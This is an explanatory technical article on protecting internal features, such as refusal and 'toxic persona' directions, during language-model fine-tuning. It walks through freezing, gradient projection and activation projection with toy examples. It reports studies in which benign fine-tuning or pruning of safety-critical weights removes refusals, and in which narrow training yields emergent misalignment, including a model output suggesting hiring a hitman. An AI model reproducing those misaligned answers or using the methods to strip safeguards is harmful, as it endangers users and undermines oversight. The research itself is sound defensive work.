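# Blocking gradients to chosen internal features during fine-tuning, and whether those features stay protected

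## Fine-tuning, internal features and what it means to protect one

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained. A company might train a general chat model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of its own task so that the model does the task better. The same training can also change behaviour unintentionally. A model trained on harmless instructions may stop refusing dangerous requests, and one trained on bad medical advice may start giving malicious answers on subjects unrelated to medicine.

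One proposed remedy is to find the internal features or weights that support the behaviour researchers want to keep, then shield them while the rest of the model trains. A *block* is any training-time rule that does this, whether it holds weights fixed, cuts the training signal at some point or penalises change. A *protected feature* is one that the person running the fine-tuning wants to keep unchanged.

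Researchers first froze important weights, or penalised changes to them, to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while training on a new one. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017, years before there were chat models trained to refuse requests.

### How a training step changes a model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To predict the next token it runs a *forward pass*, a computation from the input through a stack of layers to the output. At each token position there is a running vector of a few thousand numbers, the *residual stream*. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads from this vector and adds its own result back. With h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ and g_ℓ for what the layer computes:

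h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + g_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

To simplify slightly, each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP module, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Training needs a *loss* L, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the answers in the training examples. The *backward pass* applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the first layer and yields the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction, with the learning rate η setting the length of the step:

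θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Nothing in L refers to what the model could do before. If a weight helps to produce refusals, and moving it lowers the loss on cooking questions, it moves. The additive form of the residual stream matters here too. On the way back, the training signal obeys

∂L/∂h_{ℓ−1} = ∂L/∂h_ℓ · (I + ∂g_ℓ/∂h_{ℓ−1})

and the identity matrix I is a route around layer ℓ. Cutting the signal inside one layer therefore leaves the layers below it free to learn.

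Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. A matrix W becomes W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α is a scaling constant. The model then computes with W′, so its behavior changes even though W stays fixed. For a square W with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

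### Features as directions

Much of the work on blocking relies on the hypothesis that a model represents a property, such as "this request is harmful", as a direction in its activations. If d is that direction and h(x) is the model's activations on an input x, the feature's activity on x is the dot product d · h(x), which is large when the property is present and near zero when it is absent. *Steering* adds a multiple of the same direction to the activations to raise or lower a behaviour.

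Finding such directions by hand is slow, so researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate two-layer network, to find many at once. The encoder maps an activation vector x to a much longer list of non-negative numbers f_i(x), and the decoder approximates x as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant vector b, x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i. The autoencoder is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f_i, so that only a few are active at once. Each unit i is called a *latent*, and its decoder direction d_i is used as a proxy for a feature.

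The standard example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments. It responds to mentions in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, according to Anthropic's plain-language account. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

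Latents are a convenient but imperfect way to describe a model's activations. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside what latents can express, and a block that monitors only latents would miss it. The model's own MLP neurons are an alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give an equally sparse description.

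### Refusals lost to harmless data

The clearest reason to want a block is that very little training can undo a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand did not help much. The rate rose from 0% to 85.7% for a version trained on 256 additional refusal examples, and from 0% to 59.6% for one trained on a safety set of about 10,000. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for both models on Dolly, another harmless instruction set.

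With a batch size of 20 and five passes over the data, those 100 examples amount to only 25 gradient steps. General ability declined less than refusal did, but the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, still fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA weakened refusal far less at first. The same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

The kind of data matters as well. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment much more widely, on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 runs on the seven main models. Fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct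 refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began a numbered plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on word problems.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow data

In the second case, a new behaviour appears. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. When a user complained about their husband, one such answer suggested hiring a hitman. This is called *emergent misalignment*. It differs from a loss of refusals because the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such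 requests did not become broadly malicious.

Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment and none of the matching sets of correct answers did, so extra training alone does not explain the result. The researchers also found a sparse autoencoder latent that appears to be part of the mechanism. They call it the "toxic persona" latent because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o along the latent's direction caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed it. Protecting such a feature means keeping its activation as low as it was before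 fine-tuning.

The problem is much more common in some models than in others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the rise in eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen score may reflect the use of LoRA more than the model's robustness, since the adapters left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched.

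Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, and they argue that stopping early usually avoids it. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from the training curves of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which the bad behaviour was already growing while the model was still improving at its task. If early stopping works for a given model and task, it is much simpler than blocking gradients.

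### Four things one might want to keep

"Protecting a feature" can mean preserving the value of a weight, the feature's activity on given inputs, its effect on later layers, or the model's behaviour. People easily confuse these meanings, and a toy model shows why they should be kept separate.

Suppose an early layer outputs a signal e = 2 on a harmful request. A weight w = 1 turns it into the activity of a "harmful request" feature, a = w × e = 2. A later layer multiplies this activity by v = 3 and adds the product, 6, to a refusal score. The rest of the model supplies a compliance score c = 4, and the model refuses when the refusal score is larger than c. Suppose we then fine-tune the model with w frozen.

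| What fine-tuning changes | Weight w | Activity w × e | Effect v × a | Compliance c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | refuses |
| Early layer: e falls to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | complies |
| Later layer: v falls to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | complies |
| Another pathway: c rises to 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | complies |

When e falls, a change to a parameter outside the block has altered the feature, even though the weight is unchanged. This is *leakage*, and the remedy is a block that covers more parameters. When v falls or c rises, the behaviour has changed although the protected feature has not. This is *compensation*, which some researchers call rerouting. Wider coverage may not prevent it, because it can occur even when a block preserves its feature perfectly.

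Real models show all three failures, although the studies that found them were not testing blocks. The evidence for leakage comes from Cao and colleagues, who fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that score activations along one direction) to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their LoRA runs trained only the attention matrices, leaving the MLP weights unchanged. Where refusals had weakened, the probes kept a median of only 37% of their original separation in the outputs of the MLP modules just before the answer begins. That check covered 46 models, of which 40 had unchanged MLP weights and six had been trained in full. Freezing the MLP weights would therefore not have protected the signal.

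The same study shows that a feature can stay active but lose its effect. Models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning still represented the harm in a request, but less of that information reached the point where the answer begins. The input to a chat model ends with the user's request, followed by a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 models, with 97% to 113% of the original separation, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. On the bank-robbery request, the probe's score at this token fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after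 fine-tuning on Alpaca, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one. It stayed at 1.01 after fine-tuning on the word problems.

A probe shows what information is present, but the model may not use the direction the probe reads. The preservation was also partial. Where refusals had weakened, the activations at the end of the request moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Only the separation along the probe's direction survived, and it dropped to 84% on requests from sources not used to train the probes.

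The best evidence that an effect can survive while the behaviour fails comes from Guo and colleagues' comparison of a safety-trained Llama model before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each layer (the logit lens) to see which words the intermediate state already makes likely. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words climbed earlier and higher, as c does in the last row of the table. Recovery was correspondingly easy. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and starting the answer with an apology cut it from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training.

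Guo and colleagues place the cause in the final layer, though their evidence for this is weaker. They used *activation patching*, which replaces one model's activations with another's to find where a behaviour arises. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance. But almost nothing happens after the final layer except the conversion to words, so a patch there would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had begun. Cao and colleagues compared models that kept their refusals with models that lost them, and saw the two groups diverge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

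A model's internals can also change before its behaviour does. In the OpenAI experiments of Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona latent became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights drifted quickly in a direction associated with harmful training, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the score fell below 1.

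## Choosing which features to protect

Activity alone is a poor guide to which features to protect. Two features may both be active on a prompt while only one affects the output, according to a May 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal.

Researchers therefore intervene on the model. If deleting a component makes the behaviour disappear, the behaviour depended on that component. If amplifying it makes the behaviour appear, the component can control the behaviour. Neither result shows that the component is the only route to the behaviour. Both tests hold the weights fixed, but fine-tuning changes them and can strengthen a pathway that hardly mattered during the test.

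### Scoring individual weights

One approach scores every weight by how much the behaviour depends on it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this for refusals in two sizes of Llama-2-chat. They call each individual weight a "neuron", though the word normally means a whole unit of an MLP module, which has thousands of weights.

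They started with 420 harmful requests and the model's own refusals. For each pair, the loss L is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the refusal. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w. The *SNIP score*, which comes from research on shrinking networks by deleting weights, is the average size of that change:

I(w) = average over examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

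A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. Because the absolute value comes before the average, a weight that helps with some refusals and hinders others still gets a high score.

High scores alone pick out too much, because a model that refuses a request must also understand it and write a grammatical reply. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from the 7-billion-parameter model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would do about as well. They therefore calculated a second set of scores on ordinary instructions and took the *set difference*:

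S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

S_safety(q) contains the q% of weights in each matrix row that matter most for refusals, and S_utility(p) contains the p% that matter most for ordinary instructions. Removing the second set from the first leaves the weights that matter for refusals but matter less for ordinary instructions. The best values of p and q were around 5%.

Deleting this remainder, less than 3% of the weights, pushed the attack success rate close to 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Accuracy above 0.5 still allows a sizable loss, because guessing scores about 0.38 and a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove more than a third of the model's lead over chance.

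A version of the method that works with directions instead of single weights did less collateral damage. For each weight matrix W, Wei and colleagues recorded the layer's inputs X while the model processed refusals, then applied a singular value decomposition to the outputs WX. This finds the output directions that carry most of the signal. They call the procedure ActSVD, and repeated it for ordinary instructions. If Π_s projects onto the top safety directions and Π_u onto the top utility directions, the part to delete is

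ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Π_s first keeps the part of the matrix's output that lies along the safety directions, and (I − Π_u) then removes any of that part that also lies along the utility directions. Deleting six safety directions per matrix while sparing 96 utility directions raised the attack success rate in normal use from 0% to 71%, and accuracy was still 0.58. When the utility directions were not spared, deleting only the top safety direction cut accuracy to 0.38.

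The same study shows that correlation can mislead. Attention modules consist of parallel units called heads, and the smaller model has 1,024 of them. For more than half of these heads, a linear probe on the head's output distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most predictive heads removed fewer refusals than deleting the set difference did, for the same loss of general ability.

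These deletions show that Llama-2-chat needed the selected weights to refuse, but not that keeping those weights would be enough. When Wei and colleagues froze high-scoring weights during fine-tuning, refusals still broke down in most of their tests. SNIP also scores each weight separately, so if two weights do the same job, deleting either may barely change the loss and both may score low.

### Comparing models and steering latents

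Another way to find a target is to train a model to misbehave and then look at what changed inside it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 20 of 32 to search for the latents responsible. Their search builds on the OpenAI work that found the toxic persona latent.

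They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. For each latent k they calculated the change in its average activity:

Δ_k = average activity in the misaligned model − average activity in the original

Out of more than 60,000 latents, they kept the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most. So far, these changes are only correlated with misalignment. For example, a latent might rise because misaligned answers are blunter, without causing the misalignment.

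The next step tests each candidate by steering. If d_k is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and s is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, steering replaces the activations h at every token with

h + α s d_k

The sign and size of α set the direction and strength of the push. To test whether a latent can *induce* misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the original model in the direction the latent had moved during fine-tuning. To test whether it can *repair* misalignment, they steered the misaligned model the opposite way. If m is the share of misaligned answers, the latent's score is

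[m(original, steered) − m(original)] + [m(misaligned) − m(misaligned, steered)]

A latent that raised misalignment from 0% to 30% in the original model and lowered it from 40% to 15% in the altered one would score 0.55.

The two halves of the test guard against different mistakes. A direction can cause bad behaviour when someone pushes on it even if fine-tuning never used it, but it would then probably do badly on repair. A push that only makes the model bland or confused could look like a repair, but it would be unlikely to induce misalignment in a healthy model.

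Ustaomeroglu and Qu shortlisted 80 latents this way, then tried each at a range of strengths. For each latent, they found the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They compared the latents at those settings and kept the best 20. They also recorded whether each latent had risen or fallen, because this determines which direction of change to block.

This is good evidence that the chosen latents can control misalignment. It is weaker evidence that the misaligned model depends on them, because repair pushes against a direction instead of removing it, and a strong push could cancel an effect that came from somewhere else. The pushes were strong, with the first induction test using α = 0.7, which adds a vector 70% as long as a typical activation vector. That may be far more than the latent ever contributes by itself.

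Steering strength matters because a direction may not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These vectors were trained to do this, so ordinary latents may have more consistent effects. But Hewitt sees no reason to treat autoencoder directions as more natural, and the experiment makes it risky to infer what a latent does at its usual activity from what it does when steered strongly.

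The search also covered only one layer, only what the autoencoder could express, and only the latents that had moved most in one misaligned model. Testing latents one at a time can miss a group that matters only in combination. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the 20 latents blocked, misalignment eventually returned, and repeating the search revealed new latents that could steer it.

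### Contrasting two readings of the same text

Contrastive extraction needs only the original model and a description of the trait, so researchers can use it before anyone has produced a misaligned model, unlike searches that depend on one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf used this method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to find directions associated with a reckless persona.

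The model first generates an answer under a neutral system prompt, the hidden instruction that sets up a conversation. It then processes the answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as cautious. Because the answer's tokens are identical in both passes, any difference in their activations must come from the description of the speaker.

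Nadaf averaged the difference over the answer's tokens and repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions. A singular value decomposition of the results gave the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream that best capture the contrast. Nadaf ran the procedure separately in four domains, including medical advice and code, to see whether the model represents recklessness in the same place each time.

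To compare two such subspaces, let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning each one. For subspaces of equal dimension k,

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random four-dimensional subspaces would average 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513, which is 657 times as much.

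That ratio isn't decisive, because chance is a low baseline. When Nadaf ran the same procedure on a contrast in writing style, the style subspaces overlapped even more across domains, by 0.801. A formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code, so high overlap doesn't prove that the procedure found a persona. A more informative check tested whether the shared persona directions were just style directions. The persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, and with topic directions by 0.097.

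Interpretability research needs this kind of comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against specific alternative explanations, as Nadaf did for style.

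Extracting the directions shows only that they track the described persona. When Nadaf added the subspace to the original model's activations, the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A random vector of the same size produced none, so the subspace can control the behaviour. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or removal at that stage may be a weak intervention; the experiment doesn't show which. All of these results come from one model.

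### Whether safety has a place of its own

All three procedures rely on the assumption that the behaviour worth protecting is at least partly separable from everything else the model does. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that it does not hold.

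Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the weights of each base model from those of the chat model trained from it. If alignment training writes safety into particular directions, the largest directions of this difference are the natural place to look. The researchers then fine-tuned the chat models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping an equal share along random directions, this made the maths-trained models better at maths and the harm-trained models more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever its purpose.

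Next they trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, unfiltered training had raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and a harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Filtering reduced both increases. Across the models, it lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, without a matching advantage in safety.

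They also measured overlap between the main directions of different weight changes, using essentially the same formula as Nadaf. The greatest overlap in the chat models was between harmful fine-tuning and maths fine-tuning. One would expect it to be between harmful fine-tuning and alignment training, since these push safety in opposite directions. They also found no separate safety subspace when they repeated the work on models they had trained specifically for safety.

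This is a serious problem for any method that protects the largest directions of an alignment update, but less so for the set difference. Wei and colleagues also found that the top safety weights and directions support the model's general abilities, which is why deleting them ruined the model. Their result concerns what is left after subtracting the parts that support those abilities, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test such a remainder. The two studies are compatible if refusals depend on a large set of components shared with other abilities and a small specialised set. Blocking changes to the specialised set would then interfere little with the new task, but it would leave the shared components free to change.

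The evidence from activations supports a narrower claim than the title makes. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of activation for maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with maths. But two groups can vary along almost all the same directions and still be easy to separate. For example, two clouds of points could spread out identically in 99 dimensions and sit slightly apart in the hundredth. Their main directions would overlap almost completely, yet a classifier using only the hundredth dimension would separate them perfectly. Cao and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests in every model they examined. So a "harmful request" feature can exist as a direction even if safety as a whole has no region of its own.

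### Whether single neurons carry single concepts

Choosing what to freeze would be much simpler if the model's own neurons corresponded to concepts. An MLP neuron uses its input weights to calculate one number from the residual stream, then multiplies its output vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. Freezing the input weights and the output vector preserves what the neuron responds to and what it adds.

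Many interpretability researchers have long doubted that freezing individual neurons would isolate a concept, because of a theory called *superposition*. Under this theory, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many unrelated concepts. Freezing a neuron would then restrict a lot of unrelated learning while protecting only a fragment of the target concept. This is also a major reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

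In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Apparent mixtures are often extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" expanded during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

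Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job is partly a matter of taste. The weaker responses still matter for freezing, because holding the neuron fixed also restricts what the model can learn about steamships through it.

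*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives firmer measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, although some serve several unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the tested neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

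*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, extended that last test to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, yet the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This suggests that the list of neurons behind a given behaviour may grow with the model, though it doesn't show whether each neuron serves only one function.

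The work most relevant to freezing is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron that adds a single concept can still have more than one use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so freezing it would affect the model's handling of two unrelated facts.

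Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons tend to represent related concepts, so a researcher could list them, but no single neuron stores the fact. If facts are typical of features, a researcher could know fairly precisely what each frozen neuron does and still have frozen only part of a feature.

Neurons may still be useful for the search. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, including in emergently misaligned models, to find those responsible for the new behaviour. They also found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. Researchers could therefore run an induce-and-repair search on neurons without first training an autoencoder, and get a list of specific weights to freeze.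 Freezing those weights would not rule out leakage through the earlier layers that feed the neurons.

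## Where to place the block, and what each placement leaves open

How much leaks past a block depends on where in the training step the block acts. Researchers have placed blocks in the forward pass, in the backward pass and at the optimiser, the algorithm that converts weight gradients into weight updates. Others have added a penalty to the loss instead.

A block can leave up to three routes open: leakage through earlier layers, and compensation through later layers or a parallel path.

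### A network with four weights

A very small network is enough to show all three routes:

h = w1·x  
f = w2·h  
y = v·f + u·h

Here h stands for the early layers and f is the protected feature. The output y depends on f through v and directly on h through u, which represents the residual stream's route around a layer. At the start, x = 1, w1 = 1, w2 = 2, v = 1 and u = 0, so f = 2 and y = 2. The new task requires y = 3, the loss is ½(y − 3)², and the step size is 0.1.

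With the error e = y − 3 = −1, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w1 = e·(v·w2 + u)·x = −2  
∂L/∂w2 = e·v·h = −1  
∂L/∂v = e·f = −2  
∂L/∂u = e·h = −1

With no block, one step changes the weights to w1 = 1.2, w2 = 2.1, v = 1.2 and u = 0.1. The feature rises from 2 to 2.52, and the output y rises to 3.14, overshooting the target of 3. All four weights change, although changing any one of them could have brought y to the target.

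### Freezing weights

Freezing multiplies each weight's update by a mask m, which is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for the rest:

θ_i ← θ_i − η m_i ∂L/∂θ_i

Suppose we freeze only w2, the weight that computes the feature. After one step w1 = 1.2, so h = 1.2 and f = 2.4. The output is 1.2 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 3.0, which is the target, so training stops. Leakage through the inputs has moved the feature by 20%, even though its own weight never changed.

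Freezing w1 as well prevents that, so f stays at exactly 2. Training can then change only v and u. Their gradients are always in the ratio f : h = 2 : 1, so training moves them to v = 1 + 2s and u = s for some s. The output still reaches 3 when 2(1 + 2s) + s = 3, which gives s = 0.2, v = 1.4 and u = 0.2. In this case of compensation, the feature is unchanged, but the behaviour changes as much as it would have without a block.

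Under LoRA, the block has to cover the adapters. Leaving a matrix without an adapter freezes the whole matrix. Freezing individual weights is harder, because the product BA generally changes every entry. A mask over them therefore has to apply to the product, or the run has to train the full matrices.

### Projecting the weight gradient

Freezing a whole matrix prevents it from learning anything. Gradient projection is more selective. Let G be the gradient for a weight matrix W, and let d be the feature's direction in the matrix's output, scaled to length 1. The rule is

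G ← (I − ddᵀ)G

The update ΔW = −η(I − ddᵀ)G satisfies dᵀΔW = 0, because dᵀd = 1. For any given input x, the step therefore doesn't change the component of Wx along d. If the output has 4,096 dimensions, the step can still change it in the other 4,095.

The guarantee covers the matrix but not its input. In the toy network, f is a single number, so d is the only direction and the projection deletes the whole gradient of w2. This has the same effect as freezing w2, and f still rises to 2.4. A transformer has a further gap because many matrices write to the residual stream, and any one trained without the projection can add to the feature directly.

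Nadaf applied this kind of filter to LoRA, using the persona subspace and training only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the filter acts on the gradient of the adapter's B matrix:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

Filtering B should be enough, regardless of how A changes. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, and every output of BA is a combination of B's columns, so if B never moves along U, the adapter's output has no component along U. But each filtered matrix still changes the stream in other directions, and later matrices take the changed stream as input. In Nadaf's experiment, the filter left broad misalignment unchanged.

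One can also project on the input side of the matrix. *Adam-NSCL*, a continual-learning method that *LibContinual* (2025) describes, restricts updates so that ΔW·x = 0 for the inputs of earlier tasks. If every layer follows this rule, the first layer's outputs on old inputs stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up the network. That would preserve every feature and the old behaviour, but only on the old inputs. Real inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so Adam-NSCL restricts updates to the directions in which they vary least. This makes the protection approximate, and the restriction also limits what the network can learn.

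### Cutting the signal at the activations

A block can also act earlier in the backward pass, before the signal reaches any weights. Let δ = ∂L/∂h be the gradient for the activation vector at one token. Removing the part along d gives

δ ← δ − (δ·d)d

Stop-gradient is the extreme case because it sets δ to 0, which cuts the signal in every direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) applied the directional version to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at every token and at the output of all 28 layers.

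For a single matrix W, removing the feature direction d from the activation gradient is the same as projecting it out of the weight gradient. The gradient of W is a sum over tokens, G = Σ δ_t x_tᵀ, so removing d from every δ_t removes it from G. But projecting only the weight gradient leaves the backward signal intact, so earlier layers still receive the full gradient for changing the feature. Cutting the activation gradient removes that part of the signal before it reaches them.

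In the toy network, a stop-gradient at f reduces the gradient of w1 from e·(v·w2 + u) to e·u, which is zero at first because u starts at zero. After one step v = 1.2, u = 0.1 and y = 2.5, while f is still exactly 2. At the second step e = −0.5 and u is no longer zero, so the gradient of w1 is −0.05 and w1 moves to 1.005. This moves f to 2.01, and it settles at about 2.02 by the end of training. The gradient that reached w1 came through the parallel path and did not pass through f, but it still changed f because h feeds both paths.

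Closing the parallel path would not be enough in a larger network, because training changes activations only indirectly, through shared weights. For plain gradient descent, Grant and colleagues write the change in the activations at token t as

Δh_t ≈ −η J_t J_tᵀ δ_t − η Σ_{t′≠t} J_t J_{t′}ᵀ δ_{t′}

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to the weights. The products of J matrices can turn a gradient with no component along d into a change that has one. Take two activations that share a parameter, h₁ = p₁ + p₂ and h₂ = p₂ + p₃, and protect h₁ by removing its gradient. If h₂ has gradient g, then p₂ still changes by −ηg, and h₁ changes by the same amount. The sum over other tokens adds a similar effect, since the weights that process one token also process the rest.

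The cut also removes only the loss's pressure on the feature, and does not move the feature back if it shifts for another reason. Grant and colleagues reported that removing the component along an "evil" direction barely changed how much of that trait the model acquired from malicious training data.

### Projecting the activations

The remaining place to cut is the forward pass. Activation projection removes the feature itself while the model trains:

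h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to remove. Nadaf applied the projection at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model, removing up to four directions at each, and switched it off before testing. The projection is linear and its matrix is symmetric, so backpropagation applies the same projection to the gradient. Activation projection therefore includes the cut to the activation gradient, and also prevents later layers from using the feature at those points.

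This suits a feature that should stay inactive, such as a reckless persona. If the persona contributes nothing to the training outputs, strengthening it at the projected layers wouldn't help the model with the new task. In Nadaf's experiment, the block prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on.

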